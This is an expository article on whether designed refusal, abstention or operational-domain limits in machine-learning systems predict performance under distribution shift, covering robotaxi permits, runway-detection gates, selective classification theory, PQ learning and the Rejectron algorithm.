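# Whether designed refusal or domain restriction predicts performance outside tested conditions

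## Refusal, domain restriction and the claims they might support

Many automated systems are designed not to act in some situations. A bank's cheque reader sends a smudged cheque to a clerk instead of guessing the amount, a shop's chatbot declines to write a school essay, and a driverless taxi stays off roads outside its service area. Refusal is the general term for any designed decision not to act on an input or operate in a condition. The idea is older than modern machine learning. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, credits Chow with describing the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

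If a system is designed to refuse unfamiliar inputs, or is restricted to a domain where it should never encounter them, people may expect its good record to hold in untested conditions. That inference combines several claims, some of which are much easier to support than others.

### Predictor, gate and fallback

Any system of this kind has three parts. The predictor does the task, such as reading an amount, answering a question or driving a car. The gate, which can be learned or hand-built, accepts or refuses each case. The fallback is whatever follows a refusal, such as a stop, a handover to a person, a referral or a second model.

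*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) represents the first two parts as a pair of functions, (h, r). The predictor h maps an input to a label, the rejector r produces a score, and the system returns a special rejection symbol when the score fails a threshold. In a simple version, the score is the highest probability that h assigns to any label, so one network serves as both predictor and gate, and whatever disrupts the predictor can also disrupt the gate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a system that finds runways in images of an aircraft's approach. With a medium amount of random noise added, the detector failed on 60 of every 100 images, and a gate that relied on the detector's internal features caught only about 4 of those 60 failures.

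How often a system should refuse depends on the fallback. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models that work through maths problems. At each step, the method estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and it stops the model when that chance drops below a number representing the value of falling back, for instance on a human expert or a stronger model. The better the fallback, the earlier the model should stop. Fallbacks can also cause problems. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that robotaxis that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams.

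Safety engineers divide the problem in much the same way. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance on automated road vehicles, Hawkins asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. These requirements test the predictor, the gate and the fallback respectively, and passing one test is not evidence of passing another.

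### The basic terms

Systems refuse for different reasons. *Abstention* is refusal because the system is likely to be wrong or lacks the information to answer, as when a bird-identification app returns no name for a blurred photograph. *Scope refusal* is refusal because the request lies outside the task the operator deployed the system for. For example, an airline's booking assistant may turn away a question about income tax. *Safety refusal* is refusal because the request looks harmful, whether or not the system could carry it out, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison. Of these, only abstention is meant to reflect the system's competence; the booking assistant might have answered the tax question correctly. *Over-refusal* is refusal of an input that the system should have accepted and could have handled, such as a question to a chatbot about how to kill garden weeds.

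*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of abstention. Ambiguity rejection applies to inputs that could belong to more than one class, such as a handwritten 1 that could pass for a 7. Novelty rejection applies to inputs unlike the training data, such as a frog shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The distinction matters because a classifier may have low confidence on ambiguous inputs and still label the frog a cat with high confidence.

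Two numbers describe how a refusing system performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it accepts, and *error on accepted inputs*, which the technical literature calls selective risk, is the error rate among those alone. A cheque reader that accepts 90 cheques out of 100 and misreads two of the 90 has a coverage of 90% and an error on accepted inputs of 2.2%. Neither figure means much without the other because, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes, improving one tends to worsen the other. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote very different error rates for the same system, depending on how many inputs it accepts. For example, the image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. Accepting only the 9,000 images it was surest of, measured by how concentrated its predicted probabilities were, left 281 errors (3.1%). Accepting 8,000 left 98 (1.2%),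 and accepting 5,000 left 8 (0.16%). With a threshold chosen in advance on a separate calibration set of 1,000 images, it accepted 8,482 images and got 174 of them wrong (2.05%).

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people built and tested a system and those in which they use it. An example is a fruit-sorting camera that is adjusted in summer daylight and then run under winter lamps. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes this kind of shift, called covariate shift, as a change in the inputs while the set of possible labels stays the same. A crate of a fruit the camera had never seen would be a more fundamental shift. *Untested conditions* are conditions of a kind that the evidence offered for the system does not represent. If nobody tried the camera with a wet conveyor belt, a wet belt is an untested condition, even if it turns out to be harmless.

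For vehicles, the central term is *operational design domain* (ODD), which means the conditions (roads, weather, hours, speeds) in which a driving system is designed to work. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of an ODD limited to motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at speeds up to 60 km/h. Shakeri stresses that an ODD is specific to one system and changes whenever the sensors or the design change.

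An ODD is a statement of intent, and readers can infer too much from it about performance both inside and outside the domain. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard view that developers can guarantee a level of safety only within an ODD that they have clearly specified and tested. The lack of a guarantee outside the ODD doesn't mean that the system will fail there. Most of the 13 practitioners interviewed for the paper wanted a further description of conditions outside the ODD in which the system performs worse but remains safe. Conditions inside the ODD may also be untested. Dario and colleagues point out that training data may cover only part of a declared domain. When they checked a standard set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against their own ODD, only 64% fell inside it.

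### Boundaries a system can observe and boundaries it must recognise

A system can enforce some limits by checking something directly observable. A taxi, for example, can compare its satellite position with a map, or read a clock or speedometer. Other limits require the system to recognise a condition, such as floodwater on the road or an off-topic question, and that judgement can itself fail in new conditions. Direct checks can fail too, because maps go out of date and satellite signals drift, but a strange-looking street may well make a flood detector less reliable without affecting a clock.

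Permits tend to mix the two. California's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2022) authorised the robotaxi company Cruise to carry passengers on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, but not in heavy fog or heavy rain. A clock and a speedometer are enough to check the hours and speed, but someone or something has to judge when fog or rain is heavy. As of March 2024, Mercedes-Benz's entry in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) list *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* similarly limited the company to named freeways in daytime and excluded flooded highways, heavy smoke and heavy dust.

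A small change of wording can change how a limit has to be checked. Shakeri's example begins with roads "where pedestrians are prohibited", which can be checked on a map. When he translates the sentence into formal logic, it becomes a variable that is true whenever a pedestrian is on the road, so the vehicle has to detect the pedestrian. For chatbots, hardly any of the boundary is observable. An operator can control who logs in, but deciding whether a message concerns a booking requires interpreting it.

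The runway experiment shows what each kind of gate misses. The ODD specified a cone of permitted positions and angles for the approaching aircraft, along with clear daylight and no fog or rain. One gate checked only the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone. When Dario and colleagues brightened, blurred or fogged the images, the position data did not change, so this gate caught none of the altered images. A second gate measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and refused any image outside the usual range of the training data. After a medium change in brightness, the detector failed on 45% of images, and the second gate caught nearly all of those failures.

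However, the gate did not help with medium-strength frosted blur, which imitates the view through icy glass. The detector failed on 39% of images, and the gate caught only a small part of these failures, equal to 6% of all images. It also refused another 13% of all images that the detector had got right. The detector was therefore wrong less often on the refused images than on the full set. The published shares imply an error rate of about 41% on accepted images, slightly worse than with no gate.

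Nobody can tell from the design which of these two cases a new condition will resemble. The same difficulty lay behind Waymo's 2026 recall of 3,791 robotaxis whose software could slow for standing water and then drive into it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). A gate also can't enforce limits that nobody thought to write down. Hawkins warns that if an ODD omits an important condition, the whole assurance process may miss it too.

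### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite a refusing design as grounds for confidence may have any of these in mind:

- (A) The system is accurate on the inputs it accepts, in tested conditions.
- (B) It is equally accurate on the inputs it accepts in untested conditions.
- (C) The gate will refuse what the predictor cannot handle.
- (D) The predictor would do well, or badly, if someone removed the gate.

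Ordinary testing supports Claim A, and statisticians can attach formal guarantees to it as long as new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Under California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, most manufacturers seeking a deployment permit must provide this type of evidence by certifying to the California DMV that they have tested at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". These tests give some evidence of how the vehicle performs within that domain, but not of how it performs on roads or in weather outside it, or of whether it would detect that it had left.

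Accuracy in tested conditions does not guarantee accuracy in untested ones (claim B), because the mix of accepted inputs may change. For example, unfamiliar inputs may make up one in a hundred of the inputs a gate accepts during a test, but one in three of those it accepts during a storm.

It also does not entail that the gate will catch the predictor's failures (claim C). A test with no unfamiliar inputs will not expose a gate that cannot detect them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) observes that current metrics largely treat errors on familiar inputs and detection of unfamiliar ones as independent. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which studies recordings of the brain's electrical activity, a gate based on the model's confidence improved accuracy on familiar recordings, but only a separate detector of unfamiliar data gave effective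 protection against unfamiliar ones.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not establish claim C, because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a detector, using the known origin of each image, for two neural networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the network's categories, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more with altered images or deliberate attacks.

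Claim D does not follow in either direction. Suppose two cheque readers publish identical results, in which each accepts 85% of cheques and misreads 2% of those. The first refuses all cheques in green ink, which it would have read as well as any others, so its error rate without the gate would still be 2%. The second refuses cheques that it would misread nine times out of ten, so its error rate without the gate would be about 15%. Real gates lie somewhere in between. Of the 1,000 images with the lowest top predicted probability, the classifier in *ShiftGuard* misclassified 425 and got the other 575 right. Guérin and colleagues found that one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80% when they doubled the brightness of its test images, and to 38% when they quadrupled it. A gate that refused everything at double brightness would mostly refuse correct answers.

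### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how far these claims can separate. Suppose that inputs come from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, the set-up that *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses for its theory. Let p be the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the share of them that the gate refuses, and f the share of familiar inputs that it refuses. Let u and e be the predictor's error rates on unfamiliar and familiar inputs. If refusals are independent of errors within each group, then

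$$\text{error on accepted inputs} = \frac{p(1-d)u + (1-p)(1-f)e}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The denominator is the coverage. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 2% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and its gate needlessly refuses 5% of familiar inputs. The table shows what happens to 10,000 inputs in two settings.

| | p = 0.1, d = 0.9 | p = 0.5, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs accepted | 100 of 1,000 | 2,500 of 5,000 |
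| Of which wrong | 40 | 1,000 |
| Familiar inputs accepted | 8,550 of 9,000 | 4,750 of 5,000 |
| Of which wrong | 171 | 95 |
| Coverage | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| Error on accepted inputs | 2.4% | 15.1% |
| Error with no gate | 5.8% | 21.0% |

In the second setting the system refuses twice as many inputs and is wrong six times as often on those it accepts, although the predictor's two error rates have not changed. An operator who watched only the refusal rate would see it rise from 13.5% to 27.5% and might conclude that the safeguard was providing more protection. Changing p or d alone raises the error less. The error is 5.6% if p rises to 0.5 and d stays at 0.9, and 4.1% if d falls to 0.5 and p stays at 0.1.

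A d of 0.5 is realistic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared gates on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text, with each gate set to accept 80% of all texts. One gate removed 34% of the unfamiliar texts, while another removed 60% and had a much lower error as a result. Coverage could not have distinguished these gates because it was the same for both.

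In a test with only familiar inputs, p is zero and the formula reduces to e. The quantities d and u, which claims B, C and D depend on, drop out. The result is therefore 2% error at 95% coverage whether the gate would catch nine in ten unfamiliar inputs or none, and whether the predictor would get most of them right or all of them wrong.

The independence assumption is a simplification that designers work hard to break. A useful confidence score identifies likely errors within each group, which brings the true figure below the formula's. Confident mistakes, like those on the frosted runway images, raise it. Replacing u and e with the error rates among accepted inputs makes the formula exact, but that requires measuring how often the predictor errs on the unfamiliar inputs the gate accepts, which nobody has done for untested conditions.

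### The case for refusal

The bottom rows of the table also support the argument in favour. The gate lowers the error rate in both settings, from 5.8% to 2.4% and from 21% to 15.1%. In this model, even an imperfect gate lowers the error rate whenever the predictor is worse on unfamiliar inputs and the gate refuses a larger share of them than of familiar ones, because unfamiliar inputs then make up a smaller share of those the predictor answers.

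Refusal can greatly raise accuracy on the inputs a model accepts. Davidov and colleagues tested language models on a set of olympiad problems. One model got 16% right when it had to answer every problem, but 64% of those it answered when it could abstain on nine in ten. Another went from 43% to 91%. These results measure accuracy on accepted inputs from a benchmark, so they bear on claim A. The brain-recording experiment comes closer to supporting claim C, at least for the kind of unfamiliar data it used. When unfamiliar recordings were added, the share of recordings the detector accepted fell from 98.5% to 49.5%, while accuracy on the accepted recordings stayed at about 81%.

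The measured benefit of a gate depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all inputs or only of accepted ones. On the unaltered runway images, three gates in series cut the share of all images with an uncaught error from 20% to about 10%. They also refused images that the detector had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the whole set. From these figures, the error rate on accepted images works out to about 18%, close to the original 20%, so the system made half as many mistakes mostly by giving fewer answers. That may still be worthwhile if a pilot can take over, though Dario and colleagues judge the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

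Restricting a system by an observable boundary, such as a map limit or a decision to close for the day, lowers p because it keeps many unfamiliar inputs from arriving. A recognising gate has to catch those inputs as they arrive, which depends on d. Developers rely on lowering p when they confine automated vehicles to factory sites, harbours and mines, a practice Heyn and colleagues describe. Regulators can also impose limits. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the state may restrict a fleet's size, its speed, and the locations and weather in which it operates when public safety requires it. Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service during a storm, as reported in CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). If a service stays open, a map boundary does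 not prevent its vehicles from encountering fog inside the permitted area.

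## What can be proved about a system that may refuse

A map boundary works without any theory, but a gate that has to detect trouble needs one. Mathematicians have studied such gates since the 1950s. Most of the guarantees they have proved support claim A, and a few support claim B under conditions that a developer may be unable to meet.

### The cost of an error against the cost of a refusal

Suppose that a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of α, a number between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer to an input has probability q of being wrong, answering has an average penalty of q, so the system minimises its average penalty by refusing whenever q exceeds α. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described this rule. If a misread cheque costs a bank £50 and having a clerk read a cheque costs £1, α is 0.02,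 and the machine should refuse any cheque that it has more than a 2% chance of misreading.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the refusal rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold from 2% to 1.9%, and the machine refuses an extra 1% of all cheques. It would have misread about 2% of those, so misreadings fall by about 0.02% of all cheques. Adding up these reductions for every small step between zero and the chosen threshold gives the machine's error rate.

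All this depends on the true value of q. A real system estimates q from data, and an estimate that is right for ordinary cheques may be badly wrong for cheques written in a new kind of ink. The machine would then go on accepting and refusing cheques as before, but the error rate the bank calculated would be false.

The rule also needs an explicit penalty for a refusal, which a hospital might find hard to set. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyses an alternative without one. The user sets a maximum error on accepted inputs, and the best system is the one with the highest coverage within that limit.

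### Answering only when every candidate rule agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) examines how much coverage a system must give up to keep its error below a given ceiling. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this relation the risk-coverage trade-off and describe it as a curve. The curve runs from a system that answers everything and accepts some errors to one that refuses as much as it must to never be wrong. They assume a noise-free world, in which some rule in a known class labels every input correctly.

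For a learner that must never be wrong, they propose a gate that uses no confidence score. The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits the training data and answers only when all of them agree. If the class is finite, the refusal rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the class is infinite, a learner that is never wrong can be forced to refuse everything. This happens on some distributions even with linear classifiers, which split the inputs with a straight line or plane.

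El-Yaniv and Wiener define both coverage and error as averages over the distribution that supplied the training data. Their gate nevertheless stays accurate when the distribution changes, although its coverage may fall. The correct rule is always among those that fit the data, so when all of them agree on an input, their shared answer is correct, wherever the input came from.

For example, suppose that milk is sellable if its storage temperature stayed below some unknown limit. In the training data, batches stored at 1 to 4 degrees were fine, while batches at 9 and 14 degrees had spoiled. Every rule in the class that fits these data passes milk stored below 4 degrees and fails milk stored above 9, so the gate answers in those ranges and refuses in between. If a new dairy's batches all arrive at 5 to 8 degrees, the gate refuses all of them and makes no mistakes. But if freezing also spoils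 milk, the correct rule is not in the class. The gate would then wrongly pass a batch stored at −18 degrees, because every rule that fits the data passes milk stored below 4 degrees.

### Thresholds chosen on held-out data

Nobody can list all the rules a neural network might have learned, so developers usually rely on a confidence score. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained network and let the user choose an error rate. The network then refuses as many inputs as needed to meet that rate with high probability.

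A guarantee of this kind usually rests on labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. Suppose that at some threshold the network accepts 1,000 of these inputs and gets 10 wrong. The observed error is 1%, but the true error could be higher. If the true error on accepted inputs were 1.7%, a count of 10 or fewer would occur only about one time in 20. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true error is below 1.7%. If the developer tries ten thresholds and keeps the best, a low count is more likely to be due to chance, so each test has to be stricter. Allowing each test only a 0.5% chance of giving a bound that is too low raises the bound for the same count to about 2.1%.

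The calculation assumes that future inputs are drawn from the same source as the held-out ones. Without that assumption, "one time in 20" has no meaning. Suppose that new conditions make inputs like the ten misread ones 20 times as common and leave the frequency of the others unchanged. There are now 200 wrong answers for every 990 correct ones, so the error on accepted inputs is 17%, even though neither the confidence scores nor the threshold has changed. In practice, the scores often become less reliable too, as experiments on image classifiers have found. Certificates for language model outputs that rest on held-out data depend on the same assumption about future inputs.

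A weaker assumption preserves part of the guarantee. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in the old conditions, the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong can rise at most k-fold. A developer who can justify a k of 2 or 3 has a usable bound. However, the assumption fails if a kind of input appears that never occurred in the old conditions, since no finite k covers an increase from zero.

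### Why a system that always answers cannot have a general guarantee

For inputs of a new kind, no amount of old data can guarantee correct answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a system that learned to find abnormal lung scans before COVID-19 appeared. Two labelling rules could agree on every old scan, yet one could count the new disease's marks as abnormal and the other count them as normal. The training data are the same under both rules, so the system gives the same answers under both, and any answer about a new scan is right under one rule and wrong under the other. If the system answers for every new scan, it must be wrong on at least half of them under at least one of the rules, whereas a refusal is not an error under either.

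Permission to refuse still does not give a general guarantee if the developer fixes the gate before seeing any new inputs. Suppose that milk is sellable between two unknown temperatures, and that every training batch was bad. The sellable range could lie in any gap between the tested temperatures. A gate that refuses every gap refuses nearly all ordinary milk. If the system accepts a gap and labels the milk in it bad, but that gap is the sellable range, it will be wrong about every batch in a delivery that falls inside the gap. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that even for a class as simple as intervals on a line, a general guarantee requires unlabelled examples from the new conditions.

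They also describe an attack that defeats any gate that judges inputs one at a time. A spammer who finds one forbidden image that the filter accepts can send it a million times. The filter will accept every copy, because the suspicious cluster is visible only in the batch as a whole.

### PQ learning

The framework that Goldwasser and colleagues built on this observation is called PQ learning, after the two distributions involved. P is the distribution of the old conditions and Q that of the new ones. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q. It returns a predictor h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. Write y(x) for the correct answer to x. Two quantities measure the result:

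$$\text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S], \qquad \text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq y(x)]$$

Here rej_P is the share of old-style inputs, drawn from P, that the system refuses, and err_Q is the share of new-style inputs, drawn from Q, that it accepts and gets wrong. A learner PQ-learns a class of rules if, for any P and Q and any correct rule in the class, it keeps rej_P + err_Q below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

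It may seem odd to limit refusals in the old conditions when the new ones are the worry. But no learner can promise to answer many new inputs, because the old data may not determine the answer to any of them. What can be proved is that

$$\text{rej}_Q \le \text{rej}_P + |P - Q|$$

where |P − Q| is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A system that refuses 1% of old-style inputs will refuse at most 31% of new ones if the distance is 0.3. If the distance is 1, it may refuse them all.

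The definition of err_Q also matters for claim B, which concerns errors on accepted inputs, because err_Q counts errors as a share of all new inputs. Suppose err_Q is 1%. If the system accepts 90% of new inputs, its error on accepted inputs is 1.1%. If it accepts 2%, half of its answers may be wrong. Counting refusals takes no labels, so a developer with a sample from Q can also estimate coverage there.

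### How Rejectron works

The algorithm that achieves this guarantee is called Rejectron. It looks for places where the old data leave the answer open and new inputs actually occur:

1. Train an ordinary predictor h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on all the labelled examples and disagrees with it on as many still-accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If the disagreements amount to more than a share ε of the new inputs, refuse every input on which the two rules differ, and go back to step 2.
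4. Otherwise, stop.

In the milk example, milk is sellable between two unknown temperatures. The labelled batches are sellable at 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 degrees and unsellable at −18, −12, −6, 9 and 14. A new dairy sends ten unlabelled batches, stored at −15, −8, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12 and 20 degrees. We set ε to 0.15, and h classifies milk as sellable from 1 to 4 degrees.

In the first round, the search finds the rule "sellable from 1 to 8.5 degrees". It fits all ten labels and disagrees with h on the batches at 5, 6, 7 and 8 degrees. That is 40% of the new batches, so the algorithm refuses everything above 4 and up to 8.5 degrees. In the second round, any rule that fits the labels can differ from h only between −6 and 1 degrees or between 4 and 9. None of the six remaining batches lies there, so the algorithm stops. It answers those six correctly and refuses the other four.

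In the proof, the correct rule fits the labelled examples, so the search includes it. If h's errors on accepted inputs amounted to more than a share ε of all the new inputs, the search would find at least that much disagreement and could not stop. Refusals stay rare in the old conditions because the algorithm never refuses a labelled example. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which limits how far the gate can overfit.

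The finished gate still accepts milk stored at −3 degrees and classifies it as bad, although the labels leave that case open. The algorithm did not learn to refuse such milk because none of the new dairy's batches had been that cold. A gate that required unanimity would have refused it. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, note that such a gate can refuse every input even when nothing has changed. Rejectron avoids this by protecting only against conditions like those in its unlabelled sample. If the dairy's cooling system later fails in a different way and batches start to arrive at −3 degrees, the guarantee no longer applies.

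### What the guarantee costs

The most obvious requirement is an unlabelled sample from the new conditions. This is easy to get when inputs arrive in batches. A platform can run its image filter overnight on the day's uploads, and a hospital can re-examine a month of scans. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such checks are useful even in hindsight, for instance to notice a new disease. But a car encountering a flooded street for the first time has no batch to examine. A developer can cover several new conditions at once by pooling samples, but needs a sample from each.

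The guarantee also assumes that the correct answer to a given input stays the same. If the law on explicit images changes, the old label for a picture may become wrong. Unlabelled data cannot reveal such a change because, as *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) notes, only shifts in the inputs can be identified without labels. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs in both conditions, no learner can push errors plus refusals below a level proportional to the square root of η. If the best rule errs 1% of the time, that level is around 10%, up to a constant factor.

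A useful guarantee also requires many examples. Rejectron's guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures the class's flexibility and equals 2 for intervals. With 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the theorem guarantees at 95% confidence only that err_Q is at most 26% and rej_P at most 13%. With a million of each, the limits fall to about 3% and 1.5%. Actual performance may be far better, since the theorem covers even the worst possible P and Q. But the VC dimension of a large neural network can run into the millions, and the bound is then useless at any realistic sample size. Halving the bound takes roughly four times the data, compared with twice the data in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no PQ learner can improve on this rate.

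Kalai and Kanade got around this limit by going back to Chow's fixed price for a refusal. Their learner considers every rule that fits the labelled data and chooses its refusals to minimise the cost under the worst of those rules. If v is the VC dimension, the average cost per new input is at most

$$\alpha\,|P - Q| + \frac{2v \log_2 3n}{n}$$

If a tenth of new inputs are of a kind absent from the old data and the rest look like the old ones, the distance is 0.1. With intervals, 10,000 examples and a refusal penalty α of 0.2, the bound is 0.02 + 0.006. This is almost the loss of a learner told exactly which inputs were new. When the old and new conditions have nothing in common, the first term is α, the loss from refusing every input, so the bound guarantees nothing better than refusing everything.

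Frequent refusal can itself cause harm. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against PQ learning where the training data underrepresent some groups of people, and recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning at all. Commercial systems that classify gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers had trained them on light-skinned ones. A PQ learner trained on such data might refuse to classify dark-skinned people far more often than light-skinned people.

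Little of this has reached practice. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a variant of Rejectron on handwriting, training it on lower-case letters and adding capitals or repeated errors to the test set. It answered with high accuracy and refused mostly the added letters. Ginsberg and colleagues found the original algorithm impractical for larger problems because it handles only two classes, has no protection against overfitting, and copies the training set once for every example in it, so 10,000 examples become 100 million in each round. They replaced the copies with a simple weighting and used the result to warn of shifts in the data. Their method trains new models to agree with the deployed one on old data and disagree with it on new data. If the new models disagree with it more on the new inputs than on unseen inputs of the old kind, the inputs have probably shifted in a way that matters. They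 report better detection than earlier methods from as few as ten new examples. Their theorem shows that excess disagreement implies a shift, but not that the deployed model is accurate when there is no excess.

### Refusing a whole batch or stopping partway

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), introduced in 2024, the learner receives the same data but may refuse the entire new batch, rather than individual inputs, if it detects a shift. If there is no shift, it must answer accurately.

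Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, explain that all earlier PQ algorithms relied on subroutines that are computationally infeasible even for simple classes. The first TDS algorithms were attractive because they were much faster, but they could refuse a whole batch over a shift smaller than the error the user was willing to accept. The 2024 algorithms improve on both. The TDS version tolerates a total variation distance of about the size of the target error. The PQ version repeatedly finds regions with far more new points than the old distribution would produce, and refuses those regions.

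These gains depend on assumptions about the old data, for instance that they follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Most of the algorithms allow for noisy labels, but this can make them impractically slow. To learn a linear classifier from noisy data, the running time of the PQ version is the number of input dimensions raised to a power of roughly 1/ε⁴, where ε is the target error. For a target error of 10%, that power is around 10,000, so the algorithm is efficient only in theory. With noise, the achievable error also depends on whether any single rule in the class works well in both the old and the new conditions, which nobody can check without labels from the new conditions.

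*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to systems that act over time by imitating an expert. Its example is a car trained only on dry, sunny roads that then encounters a blizzard. The learner sees what the expert did in the training environment, but only the situations the expert passed through in the new one, as in dashcam footage without a record of the steering. It has to produce a policy that rarely stops in the training environment and does about as well as the expert in the new one until it stops.

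Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of others that also fit, called validators. The system follows the first policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. If 19 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool of policies, the chance that the challenger is strictly the first of the 20 to disagree with the chosen policy is at most one in 20. A result from game theory turns this into a way of drawing validators that works against every possible challenger, including the expert. If each moment were treated as a separate PQ problem, the number of demonstrations required would grow with the square of the journey's length. SeqRejectron removes that dependence when the total possible loss over a journey stays bounded.

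To drive in a blizzard, the system would still need footage of an expert driving in one. The theorem also counts penalties only until the system stops, so pulling over in a lay-by and halting in the fast lane score the same. The guarantee covers the predictor and the gate but not the fallback.

### Whether a system can learn what is unfamiliar

A developer who has no sample from the new conditions might hope to train a general detector of unfamiliar inputs on familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when this is possible. In their model, an unknown share p of test inputs is unfamiliar, and the learner must sort familiar inputs into the right classes and flag the rest. They call the problem learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's performance approaches that of the best rule available to it, at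 a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

They found a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy. Let R_in(h) be the average loss of a rule h on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its average loss on unfamiliar ones. Then for every p,

$$\inf_h \big[(1-p)R_{\text{in}}(h) + pR_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-p)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + p\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

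The left side is the lowest total loss that a single rule can achieve. The right side is the lowest total loss if familiar and unfamiliar inputs could each have their own rule. The two are equal only if a single rule can achieve the lowest possible loss on both kinds of input.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs breaks this condition. For example, a detector trained on healthy leaves might later be used on leaves with a new disease, where 10% of healthy leaves have spots that look exactly like those on 30% of diseased leaves. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on healthy leaves, and one that refuses everything makes none on diseased leaves, so the right side is zero. But any single rule must either accept or refuse the spotted leaves. Accepting them misses 30% of the diseased leaves, and refusing them loses 10% of the healthy ones. Accepting is better only if fewer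 than a quarter of all leaves are diseased, and a training set of healthy leaves contains no information about that share.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if those inputs may have any distribution. Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection remains unlearnable for rule classes of limited flexibility, including typical neural networks, when the number of possible inputs is infinite. The same kind of result holds when detection is measured by AUC, a common benchmark score for how often a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

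Detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the class contains almost every possible rule. A learner could then accept the inputs it has seen before and refuse the rest. The number of possible digital images is finite, but even for grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels it exceeds 10^1,800. Restricting the possible distributions can also make detection learnable. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule comes close to the best possible performance both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. A developer can check this condition only after deciding which unfamiliar distributions to consider.

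*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that OOD detection is learnable whenever a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense contains a perfect detector. If the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, no detector can guarantee a total error below p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of inputs that are unfamiliar. When one input in ten is unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, compared with a 10% error from accepting every input.

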